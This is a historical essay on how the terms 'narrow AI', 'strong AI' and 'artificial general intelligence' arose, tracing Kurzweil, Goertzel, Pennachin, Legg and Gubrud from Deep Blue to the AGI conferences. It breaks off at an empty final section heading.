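# "Narrow AI" and the naming of artificial general intelligence: Kurzweil, Goertzel and Legg

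## Background: specialised AI research around 2000 and the words for its opposite

Narrow AI may do one specific kind of task very well, but it cannot apply that ability to other tasks. A program that only plays chess is narrow. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can solve many kinds of problems in many domains, including new ones, and is called "general" to contrast it with narrow programs. In the early 2000s, a small group of writers and researchers thought that almost all existing AI was narrow, and they looked for a name for the other kind. Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI". Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin adopted "artificial general intelligence", which Shane Legg had suggested, and that name lasted.

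"Artificial intelligence" began as a name for the general goal. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month, ten-person study at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, given a precise enough description of it. They wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". The proposal listed seven topics, among them neural networks, abstraction and creativity, as aspects of a single "artificial intelligence problem".

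Leading AI researchers were optimistic for the next decade. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two other founders of the field, forecast that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) takes a generation to be about thirty years, which puts Minsky's deadline in 1997.

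### How the field came to specialise

By around 2000, most AI research was specialised. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described a major shift from general-purpose programs to what he called "performance programs", which were highly competent within one area of expertise. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, dates the change to the end of the 1960s. Wang (2007), in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, places it in the 1970s and 1980s and calls it gradual, so the two accounts need not conflict.

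Medical diagnosis is a typical example of specialised AI research. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that applied several hundred rules drawn from specialists to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. It was an early expert system, a program that encodes a specialist's knowledge as rules. Speech recognition developed separately, and by the 1990s most systems relied on hidden Markov models, a statistical technique for inferring a sequence of words from a sequence of sounds. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, Korf (1997) listed expert systems, speech, vision, robotics, planning and machine learning among the subfields that by then had their own conferences and journals. He wrote that many of the people in them no longer thought of themselves as AI researchers.

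AI researchers specialised partly because specialised work gave results that people could check. Roitblat uses Simon's notion of a well-structured problem, which has a known starting state, a known goal, a fixed set of permitted moves and a definite test for whether a proposed solution is right. Chess is one such problem. Successful chess programs reduced the game to searching a tree of moves and countermoves, for which methods already existed, although Douglas Hofstadter had argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence. When a problem is well structured, researchers can show that a new program beats an older one. Nobody had a comparable test for general intelligence, and Roitblat thinks that building one is itself an ill-structured problem.

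Broken promises also damaged the field's reputation. According to Korf, researchers had promised almost continuously since about 1960 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. By the 1990s, he thought, the term "AI" had become tainted among both computer scientists and the public. He partly blamed the name, which sounded more boastful than early alternatives such as "complex information processing".

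The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) records that the growth of AI had depended largely on public funds. Most of the federal support in the United States came from the Defense Department, chiefly through its research agency DARPA. This made the field vulnerable when its funders lost patience, as they did in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods now known as AI winters. DARPA's Strategic Computing program, an example from the second period, began as a broad effort on technologies related to AI. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that after about 1990 what remained of the program was absorbed into a government initiative for supercomputers and networks.

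It is unclear how much of the specialisation the funding cuts caused. If Roitblat's date is right, specialisation began before the first cut. Not everyone regretted the change. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, saw a maturing field that had stopped waiting for a magic solution and found "solid but unglamorous results" more satisfying. Nilsson expected the field to return to programs of general competence, which would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

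### Deep Blue

McDermott was writing about Deep Blue, the best-known specialised program of the period. In May 1997 the IBM chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 in a six-game match in New York. Deep Blue was the first computer to win a match against a reigning champion under standard tournament conditions. Kasparov had won their previous match, in February 1996, 4–2.

Deep Blue chose most of its moves by search, though it relied on a stored table of openings for the first few. It generated the possible moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those replies, and so on, forming a branching tree. The tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, so at some depth the program stopped and scored each position with a formula that estimated which side stood better. It then worked backwards through the tree, assuming that each player would pick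 the move best for that player, a procedure called minimax. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning let the program skip any branch that could not change the final choice. Korf points out that the main ideas dated from the 1950s. The main novelty was its speed, about 200 million positions a second.

Between the two matches, the engineers improved the endgame databases and the scoring formula and hired more grandmasters as advisers, according to IBM's company history *Deep Blue*. This work made the machine better only at chess. McDermott observed that Deep Blue could win a game but could not recognise or pick up a chess piece, or hold a conversation about the game it had just won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that children with no chess expertise would beat it at a variant of chess that nobody had ever played. This is a thought experiment, but its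 conclusion is a safe one, because the rules, the scoring formula and the opening table all applied to ordinary chess, and Deep Blue could not replace them by itself. IBM reports that the machine's architecture was later used in finance and drug research, though it was engineers who adapted the methods to those fields.

McDermott concluded that Deep Blue was unintelligent "because it is so narrow", since breadth seemed to him to be the essence of intelligence. He rejected the more popular complaint that the machine only searched "blindly" and understood nothing. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a grandmaster's brain would look just as blind if we could watch it at work.

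IBM stated on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, apparently because the company took the term to mean imitation of human thought. Korf objected that heuristic search deserved to be called AI if any technique did. John McCarthy, the first-named proposer of the Dartmouth project, described the victory in his review *AI as Sport* (1997) as the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and a major sporting event. Computer scientists disagreed about whether Deep Blue counted as AI, and they had no settled word for what it lacked.

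### The words available before 2002

The most familiar candidate was "strong AI", but the term already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had distinguished strong from weak AI in 1980. For Searle, weak AI is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, because they let us simulate mental processes and test theories about them. Strong AI is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind and does not merely simulate one. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, paraphrases strong AI as the hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. This is a little loose, since Searle was attacking the claim that running the right program is enough to have a mind.

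Searle argued against strong AI with a story called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rulebook. People outside push notes in Chinese under the door. The person looks up the symbols, copies out the reply given in the rulebook, and pushes it back. The replies make sense to the people outside, but the person inside understands neither the notes nor the replies. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position.

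In his Chinese room argument, Searle allows the room to converse as well as a native speaker would, which is a very broad ability, but denies that this performance would amount to understanding. A machine with the full range of human abilities could still fail his test. Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a popular history of the field, misreads the argument as a claim that all AI must remain narrow, adept at one task only. Crediting a machine with mental states doesn't require breadth either. McCarthy had written in 1979 that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs, a remark that Searle quoted with some scorn. Kurzweil therefore used "strong AI" in a different sense from Searle when he applied the phrase to machines because they can do many things.

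"Human-level AI" came closer to naming the opposite of specialised AI. Nilsson wrote in 1995 of "general, humanlike competence", and ten years later he proposed a practical test for human-level AI, which was whether a machine could do most of the work that people do for pay. McCarthy also used the phrase, for a goal he hoped to reach by giving machines common-sense knowledge in the form of logic. The term implies breadth, because people can do many things, but it also specifies a level of ability. Deep Blue, a specialised system, was above human level at chess, while a machine that could learn a wide variety of tasks, each about as well as a small child does, would be general but below human level. A researcher interested mainly in breadth might want a term that didn't specify the level.

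In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel expressed another reservation about the older discussions. He said that their writers tended to tie the goal to one particular approach, though he admitted that he was overgeneralising. He preferred to keep the two separate.

### Kurzweil, Goertzel, Pennachin and Legg around 2002

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had become known for machines that read print aloud and recognised speech. Around 2002 he was writing about the acceleration of technology, a theme he developed at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

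Ben Goertzel held a doctorate in mathematics and had taught at several universities before he founded an AI company, Webmind. By 2002 he was working on a successor system, the Novamente AI Engine, and editing a book about what he privately called "real AI".

Cassio Pennachin, a software developer, was Webmind's vice-president for research and development from 1998 to 2001. Around 2002 he was co-editing the book with Goertzel, and the two were the chief architects of Novamente.

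Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had written a master's thesis on a mathematical theory of prediction, had worked for Goertzel at Webmind. He had left Webmind by 2002. He then did a doctorate in Switzerland on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind.

### Chronology, 1997–2008

Goertzel has said that his and Pennachin's book came out in 2005, but the publisher's record lists the hardcover as published on 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007. The other dates for the book and the meetings come from Wang's history and Goertzel's recollections.

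| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue defeats Kasparov. |
| 1997 | Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in an article on future technologies. |
| 1998–2001 | Pennachin leads research and development at Goertzel's company, Webmind, where Legg also works for a time. |
| 2001 | Work begins on the collection that will become *Artificial General Intelligence*. |
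| About 2002 | Legg suggests the title to Goertzel by e-mail. |
| 2005 | Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*. |
| 2006 | About 40 researchers attend the first AGI workshop, in Bethesda, Maryland. In November Springer publishes *Artificial General Intelligence*. |
| 2008 | The University of Memphis hosts the first full AGI conference. Legg completes his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. |

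## Kurzweil's "narrow AI" and "strong AI"

In 2002 the business magazine Red Herring ran an article by Geoffrey James that accused Kurzweil and other forecasters of hype. According to the Foresight Institute's *Red Herring slams hype in AI claims*, James granted that AI had made some progress in narrow applications but saw "virtually no progress toward achieving generalized AI". He cited William Greenough, a brain researcher at the University of Illinois, who thought such forecasters greatly underestimated the brain's complexity. Kurzweil replied that September in the essay *A Myopic Perspective on AI*, where he used the terms "narrow AI" and "strong AI".

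Both men thought that specialised programs had improved and that no machine yet had general intelligence, but they disagreed about whether those programs were bringing general intelligence closer. Kurzweil thought they were, and wrote that strong AI "is not a separate endeavor".

He had been defending AI along these lines for at least a decade. In a 1991 Computerworld interview, which TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050* revisited 35 years later, he called it unfair to say that AI had failed, because people stop regarding a technique as AI once they have mastered it. He pointed out that machine vision was already a $300 million business, yet people didn't count it as AI. He also said that the systems of the day could match human intelligence only "within a narrow domain", such as chess or the diagnosis of certain illnesses, and that outside it they "become idiots again". He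 expected researchers to widen the domains by combining systems, for example speech recognition with language understanding and expert decision-making.

### The definitions of 2005

Kurzweil defined both terms in *Long Live AI*, a short essay for Forbes in August 2005. He defined narrow AI as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks", and strong AI as machine intelligence with "the full range of human intelligence". Treder's *Advanced Human Intelligence* (2005) quotes the passage on narrow AI.

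Kurzweil's definition of narrow AI requires a program to match human skill, so a specialised program that plays chess badly doesn't qualify. Most later writers drop this requirement and usually mean "narrow" as a criticism, whereas Kurzweil meant it as praise. His examples were programs that routed e-mails and phone calls, diagnosed heart disease, landed aircraft and made investment decisions for funds worth a trillion dollars. He wrote that all of these had been research projects a couple of decades earlier, and that modern civilisation would grind to a halt if they suddenly stopped working.

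Strong AI in Kurzweil's sense is broad and at least as capable as a person, so it is closer to "human-level AI" than to a general intelligence of unspecified ability. The definition leaves out Searle's question of whether the machine has a mind. In the 1991 interview, Kurzweil said that no experiment could establish whether any other entity, human or machine, is conscious.

### The "Narrow AI Sampler"

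A month after the Forbes essay, Kurzweil published a much longer list of examples in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The list, titled "A Narrow AI Sampler", takes up several pages of chapter 5 and covers military systems, space exploration, medicine, science, business, manufacturing, language and entertainment. It is part of a longer discussion headed "Robotics: Strong AI", which covers the AI winter and the field's main techniques before the sampler, and strong AI itself after it.

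One of Kurzweil's examples is Deep Space One, a NASA probe. Radio signals take many minutes to reach a distant spacecraft, so NASA wanted software that could deal with problems without waiting for instructions. The software used a model of the spacecraft's parts to work out what had gone wrong. Kurzweil recounts that in 1999 it found a way around a stuck switch after its first plan failed. NASA engineers had simulated the faults to test the software, though Kurzweil presents the episode as the rescue of a mission in danger. The software did diagnose the faults and replan without help.

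Kurzweil's medical examples included programs that read electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, and offered the doctor a diagnosis. His company was working on a version that would monitor patients continuously through sensors in their clothing.

The "robot scientist", built by a team in Wales, formed hypotheses about what particular yeast genes did, chose experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart, ran those experiments with a laboratory robot, and used the results to discard hypotheses and choose the next experiment. It did a whole cycle of scientific work, though only on one type of question about one organism.

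Franz Josef Och's work on translation came closest to a general method. Och, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had written software that learned to translate between two languages from millions of words of human-translated text. Given such text for a new pair of languages, it could produce a translation system within days. The learning procedure was the same each time, but each finished system handled only the pair Och had trained it on. Kurzweil did not think such systems translated as well as people. He expected translation to be one of the last tasks in which machines caught up, because translating at a human level requires full understanding of language.

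After the sampler, Kurzweil declared the AI winter over and wrote that we were "well into the spring of narrow AI". The list is a convincing answer to the charge that AI had failed, because businesses and hospitals were paying for these systems and relying on them. It is weaker evidence that strong AI was coming, because a critic such as James could accept every entry and still say that none of the systems could do another's job.

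### How narrow AI was to become strong AI

Kurzweil therefore needed an argument that connected narrow AI to strong AI, and he began with how methods can be combined. The brain, he pointed out, consists of hundreds of regions that process information in different ways, and none of them is intelligent by itself. He had used a similar arrangement in his speech recognition business. Some of the recognisers his engineers built applied phonetic and grammatical rules written by experts, while others learned statistical patterns from recorded speech. Another program, the "expert manager", learned where each recogniser was reliable and used this to combine their answers. The combined system was more accurate than any single recogniser.

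Next, he expected each system's domain to widen as researchers combined more methods and computers became more powerful. The speech example gives this step limited support, since combining methods made a program better at recognising speech but didn't enable it to do anything else.

Kurzweil also estimated in Forbes that 10 quadrillion calculations a second would be enough to provide a functional equivalent of all the regions of the brain. IBM's Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer of the time, ran at 100 trillion, a hundredth of that. He concluded from the semiconductor industry's projections that $1,000 would buy the required computing power by around 2020.

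Kurzweil expected models of the brain to supply what existing techniques lacked. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was roughly doubling each year, and that researchers already had mathematical models of a few dozen regions, including the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He thought it reasonable to expect effective models of most of the brain within two decades, by about 2025. Engineers would add the principles they learned from these models to their existing techniques, and narrow AI would become "less narrow" until it had the full range of human intelligence and was strong AI. On this account, the move from narrow to strong AI need not depend on any single invention.

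Neither forecast came true on time. A supercomputer in Japan passed 10 quadrillion calculations a second in 2011, but in 2020 a graphics card costing about $1,500 performed roughly 36 trillion ordinary floating-point operations a second, several hundred times too few for the price. Counting simpler, low-precision operations narrows the gap considerably. By 2025 neuroscientists had mapped the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, but they had no working model of most of the human brain. Language models could by then converse about almost anything, but their development owed very little to brain scans.

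AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs Kurzweil's reasoning, quotes him calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and describing the software of intelligence as even more critical. He argued that the software would arrive in time because scanning, databases of brain data and models of the brain were all improving exponentially. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil shows understanding of the brain is growing fast in some sense, but never measures that growth in years or compares it with the growth in hardware, so the reader can't tell whether the software would be ready by his date. Doubling a scanner's resolution also may not necessarily double understanding of the brain. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, later argued that brain research gets harder as it advances because each discovery reveals further complexity.

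Drew McDermott, who had called Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow, made a related criticism in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). He had no objection in principle to the idea of an intelligent machine, but he argued that trends in computing power and scanning don't show that researchers will work out how the brain produces intelligence, let alone by a particular year.

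Goertzel replied in the same journal, Artificial Intelligence, in 2007. He conceded that Kurzweil had not proved his conclusion, but thought it unreasonable to demand proof of a technology forecast. He considered human-level AGI plausible within a few decades, and he put more weight than Kurzweil did on designing a general system directly, as he was trying to do with Novamente. This did not answer McDermott's main point. If the best route to general intelligence was a design that nobody had yet shown to work, nobody could use Kurzweil's curves to predict when it would arrive.

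### The Turing test and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil relied on the Turing test to decide when strong AI had arrived. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test suits Kurzweil's definition because the judge may ask about anything, and so can soon identify a program with only one skill. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass by 2029. He expected the "singularity", when machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition, around 2045.

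In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a life among other people, and that a machine without them would make mistakes under careful questioning. Kurzweil expected a machine to learn enough about human experience by reading.

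Under the rules they agreed on, three judges each interview the machine and three human volunteers, spending two hours with each. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the machine must rank at least as high as two of the volunteers.

Recent machines have passed easier versions of the test. In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of character. This is strong evidence that a machine can pass as human in casual conversation. It doesn't settle the bet, because an expert judge with two hours can look for inconsistencies, test the machine's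 memory of the conversation and return to a weak answer. The bet remains open until 2029, but Kapor's side looks much worse than it did in 2002.

### The cartoon of human tasks

Kurzweil gave a less formal test in a cartoon in the 2005 book. A man representing the human race is putting up signs that name things only a human can do. Signs he has had to throw away lie on the floor, for tasks such as playing master chess, reading an electrocardiogram and recognising faces. Six are still on the wall: have common sense, review a movie, hold press conferences, translate speech, clean a house and drive cars. Kurzweil thought the three tasks that depend on language (the review, the press conference and the translation) were the hardest, and that the era of strong AI would have begun once machines could do them.

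Machines can now do most of what the six signs describe, or nearly. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities in cars with no driver, and Apple and Google were selling live speech translation on phones and earbuds. A chatbot can write a competent film review. Nine humanoid robots answered reporters' questions at a press conference in Geneva in 2023, though the organisers didn't say how much of it was scripted, and current language models can certainly answer unscripted questions. Language models have also beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles designed to require common sense, but they still occasionally make mistakes that a child would not.

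Cleaning a house has proved harder for machines than Kurzweil expected. In 2005 he thought they would probably manage it within ten years. They managed the language tasks he ranked as hardest before they managed this one. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, though it often made mistakes. When another company, 1X, began taking orders for a household robot that October, it planned to have human operators take over remotely for chores the robot had not learned.

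Kurzweil has kept his 2029 forecast and now uses the term AGI. The publisher's note to his *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) gives 2029 as his forecast for human-level intelligence. In a June 2024 interview with the Observer, he forecast AGI for the same year and explained that he meant AI that can do everything any human can do, only better. That is a much higher bar than Goertzel and Legg had in mind in the 2000s, and higher than his own definition of strong AI.

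### Who first used "narrow AI"

Kurzweil was using the phrase "narrow AI" by September 2002, and he contrasted it with "strong AI". Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, incorrectly state that he introduced it in 2005 to distinguish it from AGI, and other papers repeat the claim. The book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which made "AGI" known, did not appear until the end of 2006.

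IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* credits the phrase to Goertzel instead. But Goertzel (2007) said he believed he had picked it up from one of Kurzweil's books, without saying which. It can hardly have been *The Singularity Is Near*, because Goertzel was already writing "narrow AI" in autumn 2002. He may have had an earlier book in mind, such as *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), or he may have misremembered an essay as a book. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, their chapter for the AGI collection, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote of "what might be called 'narrow AI'", which suggests that they did not expect every reader to know the phrase.

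People drew the contrast between narrow and general AI before they had an agreed name for it. *Is Software Generality Overrated?*, a post to a mailing list for futurists soon after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, described the machine as a "relatively focused and non-general system". Its author had no doubt that software would one day be as broad as people are, but wondered how long the drawbacks of generality would delay it, since employers often hire people to do one narrow task all day. Kurzweil may have been the first to use "narrow AI" as a label. The best evidence for this is Goertzel's recollection, which shows only where Goertzel found the phrase.

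## How "artificial general intelligence" was chosen and spread

Goertzel took "narrow AI" from Kurzweil, but he did not want "strong AI" as its opposite. He needed a title for the book he was editing with Pennachin, a collection by researchers who hoped to build machines that think at least as broadly as people. Its working title was *Real AI*.

Goertzel later called "real AI" a private name, but he had used it publicly at least once. In *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001), he defined it as the creation of programs with general intelligence, self-awareness, autonomy, and integrated cognition, perception and action. This definition requires more than breadth, since a program might solve many kinds of problems without being self-aware.

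### The e-mails of 2002

By about 2002 Goertzel had decided that *Real AI* was too provocative a title, because it implied that everyone else's AI was fake. He told Muehlhauser that narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense". In a 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI*, he said that his own narrow AI work, which applied machine learning to genetic data and to the sentiment of chat messages, was real too.

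Goertzel e-mailed friends to ask for a better name. They discussed "broad AI", "wide AI" and "general AI", and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), Legg recalls that Goertzel wanted to write about the old vision of thinking machines that could do many different things, at a time when a typical system only played poker or only turned text into speech. Legg replied that if they wanted generality, they should put "general" in the name. He also thought "AGI" was easy to say.

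Pei Wang, another former Webmind employee, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order. The others turned it down because they expected Americans to read the abbreviation, GAI, as "gay". Legg's order also had the advantage of keeping together the words "general intelligence", a phrase psychologists already used.

Goertzel was not very enthusiastic about "AGI", which he thought lacked the pizazz of "artificial life", the name of a field that studies lifelike processes in software and machines. But "AGI" was the best suggestion he received.

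### The arguments over the names

Goertzel had two objections to the term "strong AI", which he explained on his blog in August 2011. First, the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", and he thought it needlessly insulting to call existing systems weak when Deep Blue, for example, was a rather strong chess player. Kurzweil avoided the insult by contrasting "strong" with "narrow", but those are not opposites. Second, Searle had already given the phrase a meaning in philosophy.

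The insult mattered because Goertzel wanted other AI researchers to take the book seriously. He and Pennachin were less careful to avoid insulting them elsewhere. The book's description on the publisher's page contrasts AGI with "run-of-the-mill" AI research and opens with a quotation from Marvin Minsky, who calls existing programs "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

Goertzel does not list "human-level AI" among the titles they discussed in 2002. The term would not have suited him, because he expected machines to go well past people. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026). That remark came 24 years after the e-mails and concerned superintelligence, so it is only indirect evidence of what he thought in 2002. But it fits his description of the book's subject as broad abilities "at the human level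 and beyond".

Goertzel argued for "artificial general intelligence" because it was obviously linked to "AI", a term everyone knew, and to the psychologists' g factor. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even seemingly unrelated ones. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence or g, contributed to performance in every subject, alongside abilities specific to each. Psychologists now estimate g from the correlations among many different mental tests, and an IQ score is an approximate measure of it. In the 2020 interview, Goertzel attributed the g factor argument to Legg and Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur who also took part in the discussion.

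The analogy is limited because the g factor describes how people differ from one another. Even people with low scores can talk, plan a meal and find their way home, so they are all general in the sense Goertzel cared about. Although the g factor gave the term "general intelligence" a respectable scientific history, it didn't provide a test for whether a machine has it.

Goertzel admitted that all three words had faults. He associated "artificial" with an artifice, or tool, whereas he hoped to build agents with purposes of their own. He has said he would prefer "synthetic intelligence", a term favoured by the AI researcher Joscha Bach.

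The word "general" is too strong, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctorate, had described a mathematical agent called AIXI that is fully general in theory, but it would need infinite computing power. Goertzel answered that generality comes in degrees. Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, objects more strongly. He dislikes the term "AGI" because he thinks even human intelligence is quite specialised.

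Goertzel conceded that nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means. Legg and Hutter had collected more than 70 definitions of it.

Legg also told Google DeepMind that not defining the term was perhaps a mistake. He had meant it as the name of a field of study, but people began using it online and asking when "we will have AGI", which turned it into the name of a kind of machine. You can't say when such a machine will arrive unless you know what would count as one. Still, Legg doesn't regret proposing the term. He thinks people needed a way to refer to general systems, and that a vaguer phrase such as "advanced AI" would have included AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which is very capable but very narrow.

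### Who used the phrase first

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, had used and defined the phrase five years before the e-mails. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) is mainly about molecular manufacturing, the hypothetical use of tiny self-copying machines to build things atom by atom. He argued that a country with such machines, or with arms factories run entirely by advanced AI, could multiply its arsenal so quickly that its rivals would feel pressure to strike first. He thought "advanced artificial general intelligence" might arrive in the first few decades of the 21st century.

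Gubrud used the term for AI systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation. They need not be conscious or work like a brain. He added "general" to distinguish these systems from the expert systems of the time, which was much the same reason as Legg's. His definition is stricter than the usual one of the 2000s because it requires human-level ability as well as breadth. Legg has said that it resembles his current definition, an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do.

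Nobody has shown that Gubrud's paper influenced the choice of the term in 2002. Gubrud wrote it for a nanotechnology conference, and both Goertzel and Legg say they learned of it only later. Goertzel called the term obvious in hindsight and joked that he was waiting for some Russian to turn up who had used it in 1953.

Accounts differ on who proposed the name in 2002. Goertzel credited Legg alone in 2011, and again when he spoke to Muehlhauser in 2013. By 2020 he was unsure whether it had been Legg or Voss, and said that maybe both thought they had invented it. Voss and Jovanović write in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) that Goertzel, Legg and Voss coined it together. Legg said in 2025 that he had proposed it.

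All three men were there, but their accounts date from nine to 23 years after the event, and none quotes the e-mails. The accounts also contain small errors of memory. Voss and Jovanović, for example, call Legg one of the book's authors, although he has no chapter in it. Most likely, Legg proposed the phrase and Voss argued for it. Goertzel's two earlier accounts agree with Legg's, and Voss's claim to have coined it jointly is consistent with Legg having said it first. Gubrud gets credit for the earliest known use. Goertzel has only claimed to have commissioned the name and spread it.

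### The book

The book *Artificial General Intelligence* took about five years to appear, so by then the term had been in use online for several years. The hardcover came out at the end of 2006, but most papers cite the book under its copyright year, 2007.

Its editors wrote that this body of work had never had a name and that they were now giving it one. They distinguished it from other AI research by its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence "in the short term". Few AI researchers at the time would have thought a short-term effort realistic.

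The twelve chapters had little in common except the goal. Goertzel and Pennachin surveyed the field in one chapter and described Novamente in another. Wang presented a logic for systems that must reason with too little knowledge and time. Voss outlined a program that would learn from experience much as a child does, and Hugo de Garis wrote about evolving artificial brains in hardware. The more mathematical chapters included Hutter's on AIXI and Jürgen Schmidhuber's on the "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about AI, contributed a long theory of how a mind is organised.

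None of these designs has led to a widely used general system. One contributor, Łukasz Kaiser, wrote a chapter that proposed searching for useful programs automatically. A decade later, in 2017, he and seven co-authors introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

### The workshop, the conferences and the journal

Goertzel made no great effort to build a community until 2005, when he began working with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality. They had met when Klein came to Maryland to film Goertzel for a documentary. Goertzel persuaded him that an AGI could solve the biological problems of ageing, and asked him to help raise money for research. Klein had little success with investors. He concluded that they should first make AGI in general better known, and the two planned a meeting.

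The workshop was held in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Klein handled the logistics, and Goertzel invited researchers from what he called his fairly small network. They charged no fee, so that the right people would come, and covered the costs themselves, with Klein paying most of them. Goertzel and Wang published the papers the next year as *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, a title easy to confuse with the earlier book's.

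The first full conference, AGI-08, followed in Memphis in March 2008. The second, AGI-09, was held in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2009, though some accounts give other dates. In his blog post, Goertzel wrote that Gubrud came to "the Second AGI Conference in 2010", and remarked that it was typical of Washington that two people living so close together had never met. The 2010 conference took place in Lugano, Switzerland, so he must have meant the one in Arlington, and he told Muehlhauser in 2013 that they had met at AGI-09. The 2006 meeting was the Bethesda workshop, which came before the numbered series.

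Goertzel wrote individually to researchers he thought would be sympathetic, including some he had never met. He found that people who didn't consider themselves AGI researchers, and wouldn't have submitted a paper, might still agree to give a keynote speech. The organisers added sessions on neuroscience, robotics and futurology, and arranged to advertise to members of AAAI, the main professional society for AI in the United States. They favoured no particular approach, which was sensible when nobody knew what would work, but it also meant that AGI researchers had a common goal with no common method or measure of progress.

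Wang took charge of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, whose first volume appeared in 2009. It grew more slowly than the conferences. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that it had been pretty quiet for most of its history, and Goertzel replied that Wang had chosen quality over quantity. The journal was also not in the main citation index, and Goertzel pointed out that many academics got credit from their universities only for papers in indexed journals.

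The conference has met every year since 2008, including in Reykjavik in 2025. Legg's failure to define the term has recently caused difficulty for the AGI Society, which runs the conference. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, so the society had to assess the model against a range of tests that different researchers had proposed.

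### How other researchers received it

Goertzel says that reactions to the name were generally positive. The goal was less well regarded. He told Musser that in the 1990s, anyone who proposed to make a machine that could really think risked being seen as "a nutcase". Legg has said that people used to regard AGI as the lunatic fringe.

At the Bethesda workshop, Goertzel realised that many AI researchers had ambitions of this kind, and in some cases research projects, but kept quiet for fear of damaging their reputations. He had picked the guests himself, so the workshop can't show how common such ambitions were across the field. The goal was not completely taboo. Nilsson and McCarthy had written about human-level AI without harm to their standing, though both were eminent by then and a younger researcher had more to lose. In the summer of 2006, *AI Magazine*, which AAAI publishes, ran a special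 issue on achieving human-level intelligence.

In 2012 the same magazine published a paper by Goertzel and co-authors, some from established firms such as IBM. Its title, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, combined the new name with the older one. Goertzel believes his efforts had a serious impact on the field, but accepts that nobody can know how it would have developed without them. Legg's career probably did at least as much for the term. DeepMind made general intelligence its stated aim, and Google bought the company in 2014. Legg's title there is now chief AGI scientist.

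### The charge of branding

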